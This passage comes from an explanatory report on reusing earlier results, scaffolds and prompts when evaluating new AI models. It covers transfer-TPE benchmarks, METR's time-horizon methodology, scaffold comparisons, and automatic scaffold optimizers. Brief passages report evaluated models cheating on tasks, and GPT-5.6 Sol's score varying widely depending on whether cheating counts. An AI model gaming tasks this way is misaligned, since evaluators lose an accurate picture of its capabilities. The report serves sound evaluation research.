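Some changes leave the search space unchanged. In one of their benchmarks, Stoll and colleagues changed four hidden settings of the prediction method XGBoost and kept the visible ones the same. Evaluators are often in this position after a release, since they have the same options as before but a different model.

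### Four strategies

All four strategies build on the Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), an optimizer that estimates one probability density for configurations that scored well and another for those that scored badly, rather than predicting each configuration's score. It then tests a configuration where the first density is high relative to the second.

Two of the strategies imitate what developers do by hand. "Only-optimize-new" fixes the shared settings at their best old values and tunes only the new settings. A team that keeps its scaffold and prompt and adjusts only the reasoning level does much the same. "Drop-unimportant" estimates how strongly each setting affected the old scores, then tunes the new settings and the shared ones with above-average influence. The developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used such importance estimates when they tuned it.

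"Best-first" starts by testing a single old winner, the best old values of the shared settings, and then runs an ordinary TPE search of the whole new space.

Transfer TPE uses more of the old data. It fits a TPE model to the old results over the shared settings, draws those settings from the model, and chooses the new settings at random. After 2(d + 1) evaluations, where d is the number of settings in the new space, it has enough results to fit a model of the new system and stops using the old model.

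A model fitted only to old results would never propose a value that did not exist in the old search. Transfer TPE therefore forces some of its samples into each added range. It first draws a complete set of shared settings from the old model and then, for each setting with an added range, replaces the drawn value with a random one from that range with probability

p = size of the added range / size of the whole new range.

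One benchmark widened the cost setting of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, from 2⁻⁵–2⁵ to 2⁻¹⁰–2¹⁰. TPE samples this setting on a logarithmic scale, so half of the widened range is new and p is 0.5. On a linear scale, p would be about 0.97, and nearly every early test would land in the new region.

The capability search from earlier has four settings, so the old model guides the first 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 tests. If evaluators add a fifth scaffold to the original four, p is 1/5, so about two of those tests would use the new scaffold, and the chance that none does is about 11%. The other settings in those tests come mostly from the old model, so the new scaffold is tried with prompts that suited the old ones. It may need a different prompt to do well, and one or two tests could easily miss that.

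### What Stoll and colleagues measured

The eight benchmarks cover four learning algorithms, with two kinds of change for each, and 54 combinations of benchmark and task. The changes included sixteen times as many units in each network layer, a different learning-rate schedule, a new kernel for the support vector machine and four newly exposed XGBoost settings. The scores came from lookup tables or models fitted to earlier results, which made it practical to repeat every measurement with 100 random seeds.

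Stoll and colleagues set the targets at the average performance that a cold TPE search reached after 10, 20 and 40 evaluations. They counted how many evaluations each strategy needed to match each target, with a limit of 400. The old searches also had 10, 20 or 40 evaluations. They chose these small numbers because a survey of machine-learning authors had found that most searches stop at 50 evaluations or fewer.

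| Old search | Target: cold search after | Best-first | Transfer TPE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 evaluations | 10 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 evaluations | 20 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 evaluations | 40 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 evaluations | 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 evaluations | 20 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 evaluations | 40 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 evaluations | 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
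| 40 evaluations | 20 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 evaluations | 40 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Best-first was 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as a cold start, and Transfer TPE was 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast. Best-first did better even though it is the simpler strategy and differs from a cold start in only one evaluation. Combining the two helped a little when the old search had at least 20 evaluations. Best-first, Transfer TPE and the cold start each failed to reach the target in at most 6% of runs.

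Stoll and colleagues could not calculate speedups for only-optimize-new and drop-unimportant because a large share of the runs using these methods never matched the cold start, even with ten times its budget. This was partly because the change added no new setting in four of the eight benchmarks, so only-optimize-new had nothing to tune and just tested one old configuration. Drop-unimportant could fail because a setting that hardly mattered before the change mattered afterwards, or because a few dozen old results gave a poor estimate of importance.

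Best-first and only-optimize-new start from the same configuration, so comparing them shows that this configuration was a good starting point but that staying with it worked poorly.

The speedup was larger when the old search was longer and smaller when the target was harder. With 40 old evaluations, the best-first speedup fell from 2.6 for the easiest target to 1.6 for the hardest, but the number of evaluations saved still grew. If the cold start needs exactly 10, 20 and 40 evaluations, best-first needs about 4, 10 and 25, saving 6, 10 and 15. A likely explanation is that starting from the old winner quickly brings the search to a good region, after which the details of the new system have to be found by testing. A capability search aims for the highest score the model can reach, so it is closer to the hard targets.

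In every row of the table, the warm start also saved fewer evaluations than the old search used. Forty old evaluations saved at most about 17 new ones. In these benchmarks, running an old model just to warm-start a new one would have taken more evaluations than it saved, but reusing results that already exist takes almost no extra effort.

### Speedups in other experiments

Poloczek and colleagues found larger savings on their simulated inventory system. Their joint model, given results from two related searches, was about 5% short of the best possible value after ten tests. Without the old results, the same optimizer was typically 25% short after ten tests, 15% short after 20 and 4% short after 50. The warm start therefore did in ten tests roughly what the cold start did in just under 50. But the old and new problems were very similar, which is unusually favourable to a warm start.

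The measured speedup also depends on the choice of cold start. Poloczek and colleagues ran a second cold optimizer, which used expected improvement, and it reached less than half of the optimum after 20 tests and only 50–60% after 50. Against that baseline, the warm start's speedup would be far more than a factor of five, but most of the extra gain would come from the baseline being weak. Stoll and colleagues used a popular optimizer with standard settings as their cold start, which makes their smaller speedups easier to interpret.

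Feurer and colleagues measured savings on Facebook's production image-classification platform. They tuned three settings for each of eight classifiers, using nine earlier searches with 30 evaluations each. After nine evaluations, their ranking-weighted ensemble had beaten the result a cold start reached after 20, a speedup of about 2.2. The cold search took around 2,500 core-hours for the largest dataset, so halving it saved a good deal of computing. The earlier searches covered different datasets but tuned the same three settings. Most evaluators would have fewer than nine searches from earlier versions of a model.

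Their larger test tuned a support vector machine and used 49 old searches. The ensemble had the best average rank from the fifth evaluation on. The older ensemble by Wistuba and colleagues improved fastest at first with one of its two threshold settings, but the cold start had overtaken it by the fifteenth evaluation.

In newer comparisons, too, most of the benefit comes early. In *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation*, Trinkle, Ha and Chan (2026) compared seven ways of weighting old surrogates on nine benchmarks, with 100 evaluations each. They measured regret, the gap between the best configuration found so far and the best possible one, but did not calculate speedups. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one method that started from old winners beat every method with random starting points. On most benchmarks, the advantage was greatest in the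 early evaluations. It lasted for all 100 evaluations on six benchmarks with one weighting rule, but on only two with another.

Old results did not always help. On a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the cold start was the best method overall. On glmnet, a form of regression, an ordinary optimizer did better starting from random points than from the best old configurations. Trinkle and colleagues checked whether transfer worked better when the best configurations of different tasks were close together, and found some relationship, but not a clear one. Methods that could give an old surrogate a negative weight mostly did worse, which fits Hvarfner and colleagues' advice to rule out negative correlations.

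Part of the measured advantage may come from using fewer starting points rather than from earlier models' results. The warm starts used two starting points and the cold starts used ten, so a warm-started optimizer began choosing its own tests eight evaluations sooner. A cold start with two random points would have shown how much of the early gain came from this difference.

Thale-Bombien, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *BBOmix*, tested transfer on 35 tuning problems for autoencoders (neural networks that compress data) applied to biological measurements. Two methods that adapt to new results were well ahead of a cold start early on, but the cold start ended at about the same performance. A third method, which relied on a configuration chosen from old results and did not adapt, started strong but soon fell behind. This matches what Stoll and colleagues saw when they kept old settings fixed.

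### What a saved run is worth

All of these speedups come from tuning conventional learning algorithms or simulators. Researchers have not shown them for dangerous-capability searches, where the settings include prompts and scaffolds and a single score is noisier. The price of running agents on general benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much money a warm start could save if the speedups did carry over.

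In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the fees for runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the median agent cost $163 for one pass, or $3.26 per task. The price per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. The most expensive pass over GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829 before discounts for reused text. The whole leaderboard cost about $40,000, even with at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run per configuration.

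More recent prices are similar. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) lists June 2026 fees for three frontier models run with the same scaffold. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 for Claude 5, $760 for GPT-5.5 and $935 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. Longer tasks can cost more. On Commit0, a coding benchmark with 54 tasks, Claude 5 cost about $12.50 per task, though Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1.20.

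This illustrative calculation combines numbers from unrelated settings. It uses the earlier search, where testing one configuration takes 120 runs (twenty tasks with six attempts at each). It assumes that a cold start would test 40 configurations, that each run costs the median $3.26, and that all 120 runs for a configuration happen in parallel and take two hours. The speedups are those of best-first for the hardest target: 1.2 after an old search of 10 evaluations and 1.6 after one of 40.

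| | Cold start | Speedup of 1.2 | Speedup of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations tested | 40 | 33 | 25 |
| Agent runs | 4,800 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Fees | $15,600 | $13,000 | $9,800 |
| Time, one configuration after another | 80 hours | 67 hours | 50 hours |

With the larger speedup, the warm start saves 1,800 runs, about $5,900 and 30 hours. At the lowest and highest prices in Ndzomga's range, those runs would cost $144 and $57,600. For a large developer, even $57,600 is small next to the cost of a wrong decision about a release, and the 30 hours may matter more when only ten days are available. For an outside evaluator with a fixed grant, the money might matter more than the time. The dollar figures exclude the time engineers spend on scaffolds and reading failed runs, which a warm start may reduce by a different amount.

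### Savings from cheaper tests

A warm start reduces the number of configurations tested. Evaluators can also reduce the computing time each test takes, and the two savings multiply. In the experiments of Thale-Bombien and colleagues, optimizers that stopped unpromising configurations early reached a low regret in a tenth to a hundredth of the computing time needed by those that ran every configuration to the end, without using any old results. Autoencoders are easy to stop early because their error can be measured after every round of training, whereas an agent's task often yields a score only at the end.

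Shi and colleagues get around this by predicting the outcome. They train two classifiers on past runs of other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and stop a run as soon as either is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the tokens agents read by 33% and the tokens they wrote by 29%. The predictions were right for 95% of the stopped runs, and an agent's measured success rate shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average. Anyone running a capability search would need to check the remaining errors closely, because a new model may recover from situations in which older agents always failed, and the classifiers could stop those runs before they succeed.

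Evaluators could also use fewer tasks. Ndzomga keeps only those that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, cutting the number of tasks by 44–70%, and finds that the ranking of agents stays largely intact while predictions of their exact scores get much worse. The ranking is what matters during a search, so evaluators could compare configurations on the reduced set and then measure the winner on all tasks. With half of the tasks, the warm-started search in the example would take 1,500 runs and cost about $4,900, plus the final measurement. However, the choice of tasks would also depend on earlier models, and the filter removes tasks that nearly every older agent failed, where a new dangerous capability would be most likely to appear.

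## What do evaluators carry over from one model to the next?

Evaluators carry over scaffolds, token budgets, task sets, scoring rules and their own knowledge of how models tend to fail. They rarely keep an archive of old configurations and scores that an optimizer could use. Most of the evidence here comes from METR's tests on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, because METR describes what it carries over in unusual detail. These tests resemble a dangerous-capability search more than tuning a classifier does, but most of the tasks are ordinary technical work.

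### How METR sets up a new model

METR summarizes a model's performance as a time horizon. It first pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and takes the typical time t of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model has a 50% chance on a task of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. With that value, a scaffold that doubled the horizon would raise the success rate on 59-minute tasks from 50% to about 67%.

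METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff evaluate a new model. They learn how it behaves, then try it on a small development set of tasks. At this stage they choose a scaffold from a short list that includes METR's own ReAct and Triframe and the commercial coding products Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), and adjust it to remove spurious failures. They then launch six runs on every task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take about a day, but repairs, restarts and checks for cheating usually stretch the process to one or two weeks or more.

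METR's staff do a warm start by hand, comparing a few familiar scaffolds and making small changes to one of them. The best-first strategy of Stoll and colleagues also began with an earlier winner, but it went on to search the whole space.

### ReAct and Triframe

ReAct is named after a 2022 framework in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR's version uses the same simple loop as the practice exercise with the flawed web server. The model proposes an action and sees its output before proposing the next.

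Modular, the basic scaffold METR used before it changed its testing software, works almost the same way. Triframe adds a decision before every action:

1. One copy of the model, the advisor, writes a plan for the next step.
2. Other copies propose six actions. Three follow the plan and three ignore it, which makes the options more varied.
3. Further copies rate the six actions on a scale from −2 to 2, so that each action gets two ratings.
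4. The scaffold runs the action with the highest average rating and returns the output.

In the web-server exercise, the advisor might suggest looking for hidden folders. One proposed command scans for common folder names and gets ratings of 2 and 1, averaging 1.5. Another guesses a password and gets 0 and −1. The scaffold runs the scan and never tries the password. If each rater scores all six actions at once, Triframe needs nine model outputs to take one action, while ReAct needs one.

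Kwa and colleagues developed these scaffolds on tasks outside the main test suite and used no task-specific prompts, so the scaffolds are easy to carry over to a new model. They can still suit one model better than another.

### Who received the tuning

METR put more scaffold work into some models than others. Ten of the twelve models for which Kwa and colleagues list a scaffold ran on Modular. The exceptions were o1-preview and o1, two early OpenAI reasoning models that seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, but the published result for that model came from a related scaffold called Duet. Triframe is the scaffold listed for o1.

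Kwa and colleagues spent about two to three engineer-weeks developing scaffolding for each of two models, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They reused this scaffolding for every other model, with minor changes at most. They say that good elicitation can make a very large difference and call their results a reasonable lower bound. Their scaffolds also used little computation per task. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so evaluators could have spent much more on each attempt.

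METR had access to o1-preview for about ten days before its release in 2024, the same length as the shortest testing period that annawang proposes. The scaffold METR had inherited from work on earlier models fit o1-preview poorly. A small amount of work on it raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the time ran out. METR therefore could not find out how much a better scaffold would add, or confidently give an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

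The work on o1 affected how METR tested later models. According to a METR post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR measured GPT-4.5 in early 2025 with a scaffold optimized for o1 and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. The scaffold may have suited GPT-4.5 less well because it was designed around o1's weaknesses and GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. METR also used Triframe for GPT-5. A METR researcher considers Triframe optimized for reasoning models in general rather than for OpenAI's models, so reusing the o1 work makes more sense for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

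Evaluators also carry token budgets over from one model to the next. In the online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, someone evidently on METR's staff wrote that METR had originally set its limit of 2 million tokens high enough not to matter, but that this choice was "possibly outdated by now". By the time it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in November 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt. METR explained that it needed part of the increase because OpenAI's newer programming interface could not return several outputs for one request, so its scaffold used more tokens for each action. The model used its budget productively but gained little beyond 5 million tokens. A limit of 2 million would probably have lowered its score somewhat.

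### The comparison of February 2026

METR relies on its own scaffolds, but Anthropic and OpenAI have invested heavily in Claude Code and Codex, so those products might get better performance from the companies' models. In February 2026, a METR researcher tested this with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start sub-agents to search code or plan next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks. The researcher ran them through existing wrappers, adding automatic retries for requests that timed out and messages showing the model how many tokens remained. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

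| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Token budget | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on chance. METR's analysis normally draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the results, with repetition, and recalculates the time horizon for each draw. Claude Code won in about half of the samples. Codex lost to Triframe in 85.5% of samples, which suggests that Triframe was better for GPT-5, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

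The researcher checked for technical faults by reading runs on tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold. In some of these, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher corrected the scores. Choosing tasks this way made it more likely that the researcher would find errors that counted against Claude Code and Codex, but they still did not come out ahead after the corrections. An automated scanner also looked for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the runs it flagged.

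The token budget was another possible problem. The researcher plotted the score each agent would have had at smaller budgets, counting any unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. A preliminary new measurement with 32 million tokens gave almost the same time horizon.

The failures the researcher noticed may explain why elaborate scaffolds helped so little. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its own to-do list too rigidly. In one run, it found at the fourth and last step that its solution was not very good but submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it repeatedly used most of them in a script that never printed the answers. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively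 and can step in when this happens, but METR's tasks allow no human input.

METR's guidelines count waiting for a user and assuming that a human will do part of the work as spurious failures, which evaluators should fix. The researcher made only minor changes to Claude Code and Codex and thinks that more small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could improve performance moderately. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these two models would not have had a much longer horizon if evaluators had switched to the developer's product almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a version of the product adapted to work without a user.

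The results don't rule out a modest difference between the scaffolds. In January 2026, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks cancels some, but not all, of that uncertainty. The researcher also said that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though probably not by more than a factor of two. An earlier test gives some reassurance, since METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

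A scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would equal three to seven months of progress, since METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every seven months over the long run and every 89 days since 2024. The effect can be larger on other tasks. Claude Code considerably raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

The researcher mentions the finding most relevant to reuse only in a footnote. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If this holds up, using either scaffold for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Choosing between the two on a development set would take little time compared with building a new scaffold. The two models come from different developers, though, so the finding doesn't show whether the better scaffold also changes between successive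 models from the same developer. A direct test would be to run a scaffold tuned on one model unchanged on its successor, an approach called frozen transfer.

Outside evaluators can also get a starting configuration from the developer, which knows most about its new model but has an interest in the result. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a setup guide for Codex that OpenAI had written for third-party assessors. For the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this and treated it as an assumption.

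### From METR's guidelines to AISI's protocol

METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt to write down what evaluators should do with each new model. METR wanted to measure the capabilities someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work, without making evaluators do all that work. It considered several threats, including that someone might steal a model and fine-tune it, and that users of a public model would try many more prompts than any testing team.

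Evaluators may stop fixing failures on the development set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may also stop after addressing the five biggest causes. If a spurious failure turns up on the test set, they can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.

In this procedure, evaluators use earlier models to check their set-up. If a new model is noticeably worse than previous generations at basic skills such as following instructions and formatting its commands, they should suspect a fault in the set-up. METR also suggested applying the whole procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score came out as expected. A check of this kind catches only severe faults. If a new model could score 20 points more than its predecessor but a badly fitting scaffold lowers its score by 15,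 it still scores 5 points higher and passes.

METR also warns that a scaffold may be too specialized if its development score is much higher than its test score, and recommends trying a less specialized version as well. This advice concerns transfer between sets of tasks, but the same problem could arise between models, since a prompt that corrects one model's habits may be useless or harmful for a model without them.

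AISI's later protocol treats elicitation more like an experiment. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardizing the practice of AISI's research groups and produced a checklist. Researchers first establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leaks between tuning tasks and test tasks. AISI has them report both negative and positive results in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

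A shared record that includes failures would help a warm start more than a record of winners alone, as Poloczek and colleagues argued in the case of optimizers. METR's published reports mostly present the scaffold it chose, and it reported in a footnote that ReAct suited Opus 4.5 better. AISI's checklist also covers the design of prompts and scaffolds, though AISI regards the more intuitive parts as norms that are still changing.

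AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different attackers could achieve. A person with little technical skill may only use a public scaffold with its default settings, while a well-funded group can build a multi-agent system. A score from a standard scaffold may therefore be a fair estimate for the unskilled person but an underestimate for the group, so evaluators need to decide which attacker's maximum they are trying to find.

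### Comparable scores or the highest score

Evaluators who keep the same configuration for every model want to know how fast models improve. Evaluators who tune the configuration for each model want to know how much the newest one can do. The two aims conflict whenever the best configuration changes. Let G_v(x) be the amount by which configuration x falls short of the best possible score for version v. Then

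f_new(x) − f_old(x) = [best_new − best_old] − [G_new(x) − G_old(x)].

When evaluators run the same configuration on two models, the measured improvement equals the improvement in the models' maximum scores only if the configuration falls equally far short of both maximums. If they tuned the configuration on the old model, it probably falls only slightly short of that model's maximum and further short of the new one's, so the comparison tends to understate progress. Suppose the old model scores 50 with its tuned scaffold and could reach 52 at best, while the new one scores 58 with the same scaffold and could reach 70. The measured gain is 8 points, but the maximum score rose by 18.

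When evaluators tune each model separately, each model gets a different configuration, and the size of the error depends on how thoroughly they searched in each case. This is why the case for a fixed configuration is strong. If one model gets three weeks of work and the next gets three days, the difference in their scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The time-horizon results have this problem to some degree, because o1 received weeks of tuning while GPT-4o ran on an inherited scaffold.

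Trends are also less sensitive to underestimates by a constant factor. Kwa and colleagues calculated when models would reach a horizon of one working month. If the true horizons were half of the measured ones, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. An underestimate distorts the doubling time only if the factor changes from model to model. If horizons really double every seven months, they grow sixteenfold in 28 months. Evaluators who always find half of the true horizon would still measure sixteenfold growth. If they found the full horizon at the start and only half at the end, they would measure eightfold growth and a doubling time of 9.3 months.

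Evaluators also use trends to make safety decisions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, with a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged this too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering. The extra tuning for o1 probably made growth up to o1 look faster, which makes such a projection more cautious, while less tuning for later models would make it less cautious.

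The best argument for tuning each model afresh is that a safety threshold concerns what people could make the model do, and attackers have no reason to use the configuration that keeps a chart consistent. A common scaffold can also favor one model over another. If GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, testing both only with ReAct would favor Opus 4.5, and evaluators could mistake that better fit for greater ability. This argument matters most near a threshold, where METR's trend lines help little and a few points can decide which safeguards apply.

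Keeping everything fixed is also difficult. In January, METR (2026) announced that it had moved its tests from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source one developed by AISI. It compared five models on the same tasks on both platforms. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78 minutes. Both models had significantly higher task scores on Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The other three showed no significant difference. On METR's newer set of tasks, the horizons on the two platforms were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes for o3, so the effect was not large or consistent.

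An old procedure can also give ambiguous results on a new model. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. A fixed scaffold cannot make results comparable when a model exceeds the range of the tasks or finds ways around them.

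Evaluators can pursue both aims by testing both models in both configurations. In this invented example, they tune a scaffold for the new model and then also run it on the old one:

| | Scaffold tuned on the old model | Scaffold tuned on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 46 |
| New model | 58 | 66 |

The new model's highest score is 66, which is the number to compare with a safety threshold. It scores 8 points higher than the old model with the old scaffold and 20 points higher with the new scaffold. A report that gave only each model's best score would show a gain of 16, but not that the new scaffold helps the new model and hurts the old one.

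Only the old model's score with the new scaffold requires extra tests, because the score of 50 already exists and a search that begins with the old winner produces the 58 anyway. In the earlier example with twenty tasks and six attempts at each, that is 120 runs, or 4% of the 3,000 in the warm-started search. METR did something similar with tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. It ran both models on its updated task set and on the original one so that it could add them to its existing trend line.

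This only works while the old model is still available. When METR changed its tasks and platform, it produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer public, some had been far from the frontier, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold's tool calls. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but had to use the old platform.

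## Do scaffolds and prompts tuned on one model help the next?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11 to 28 points higher with a scaffold that researchers had tuned on its predecessor, GPT-5.4, than with a default scaffold. In another experiment, ten scaffolds tuned on one small model did almost nothing, on average, for two models from other families. Both experiments reused the scaffolds unchanged (frozen transfer), and their results probably differ because the scaffolds fixed different problems. Neither experiment shows how much higher the new models would have scored with scaffolds tuned on them from scratch.

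All of this evidence comes from benchmarks of general agent tasks, such as software repair, command-line use and office work, not from dangerous-capability tests.

### How an automatic scaffold optimizer works

In these optimizers, one language model (the proposer) edits the scaffold of another (the executor), whose weights stay fixed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, describe a typical loop. The optimizer first runs the executor with the default scaffold and sorts the tasks by how it failed, for example by using the wrong tool or stopping too early. It sets aside about half of the tasks for a final measurement. It divides the others into search tasks, whose transcripts the proposer may read, and selection tasks, which the proposer never sees. The loop then has four steps:

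1. The proposer reads transcripts of the search tasks and suggests one limited edit to the prompt, a tool or the code that runs the agent.
2. The optimizer checks that the edited scaffold runs and that it solves one previously failed task, which the proposer chooses.
3. The executor attempts the selection tasks with the edited scaffold.
4. The optimizer keeps the edit if the average score rises and otherwise restores the previous version.

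Suppose the selection set has 20 tasks, and the current scaffold solves 9 while the edited one solves 11. The optimizer keeps the edit, but the improvement may be luck. If each task had a 45% chance of success, the number solved would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.2, even without an edit.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, measured how often such edits work. Over 18 optimization runs, the accepted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only the half of all changes that happened again when the optimizer reran the task. Reading transcripts is also an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. When Wang and colleagues planted a fault in a successful run, a language model reading the transcript almost always listed the right type of fault but named the faulty step or a neighbouring one only 57% of the time. VERSE therefore gives the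 proposer tools for testing an edit before submitting it.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tunes scaffolds on small batches of tasks. It keeps a history of past edits, including failed ones, so the optimizer can combine parts of earlier scaffolds. The tuned scaffolds beat the starting scaffolds by 9.0 to 10.0 points on three benchmarks. Park and colleagues present a switch to a new language model as one occasion to tune again, whereas frozen transfer reuses the old scaffold unchanged.

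### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Esakkiraja and colleagues tuned separate scaffolds for three benchmarks. ITBench has 40 scenarios in which an agent must find the cause of a fault in a computer system. They also used 103 IT-support workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym and 100 finance workflows from AutomationBench. During tuning, GPT-5.4 both attempted the tasks and proposed changes to the scaffolds. The team then ran the finished scaffolds on other models without further tuning.

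GPT-5.5 is a true successor to the model used for tuning. The last column below shows each gain as a fraction of the points the model missed with the default scaffold.

| Benchmark | Model | Default scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 58% |
| ITBench | GPT-5.5 | 50.8 | 78.7 | 27.9 | 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 43.7 | 20.4 | 27% |
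| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.5 | 37.8 | 48.5 | 10.7 | 17% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.4 | 57.1 | 83.2 | 26.1 | 61% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.5 | 59.6 | 84.9 | 25.3 | 63% |

GPT-5.5 gained fewer points than GPT-5.4 on every benchmark. But on ITBench and AutomationBench, it recovered about the same share of its missing points, so its smaller gains there mostly reflect its higher starting score. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, it recovered a smaller share. It ran at high reasoning on that benchmark, while GPT-5.4 ran at medium, and the extra reasoning may have let it solve some tasks that it would otherwise have needed the scaffold to solve.

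Stronger models can also gain less when the scaffold is tuned on each model separately. The optimizer in *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a new scaffold for each task. It tries two edits on the task, compares the transcripts and combines the changes that seem to help. On WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of coding, web and office tasks, this raised the open model GLM-5 from 64.2 to 75.7 and Google's stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 77.5. Both started from the OpenCode scaffold. GLM-5 also gained more on a set of legal tasks, but Gemini gained slightly more on a third benchmark. A smaller gain for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that the inherited scaffold fits it badly.

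The tuned scaffolds also narrowed GPT-5.5's measured lead over GPT-5.4. With the default scaffold, GPT-5.5 led by 10.8 points on ITBench and 14.5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym. With the scaffolds tuned on GPT-5.4, it led by 3.7 and 4.8. Evaluators who used only the tuned scaffolds would measure about a third as much progress. The lead may have shrunk because the tuned scaffolds come closer to GPT-5.4's maximum performance than to GPT-5.5's, or because they do work that GPT-5.5 could already do by itself. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing GPT-5.5's maximum.

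The table probably overstates what an evaluator would gain by reusing these scaffolds, because the scores cover whole benchmarks, including the tasks used for tuning. For GPT-5.4 on ITBench, the gain was 45.0 points on the tuning tasks and 31.7 on the held-out tasks. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the gains were 22.0 and 15.1. On AutomationBench, however, the gain was larger on the held-out tasks.

The default scaffold was also a weak baseline. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, Codex scored 41.7, two points below the tuned scaffold and well above the default's 23.3. An evaluator who switched from the default to Codex would have gotten most of the gain without tuning.

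### Siblings, older models and other families

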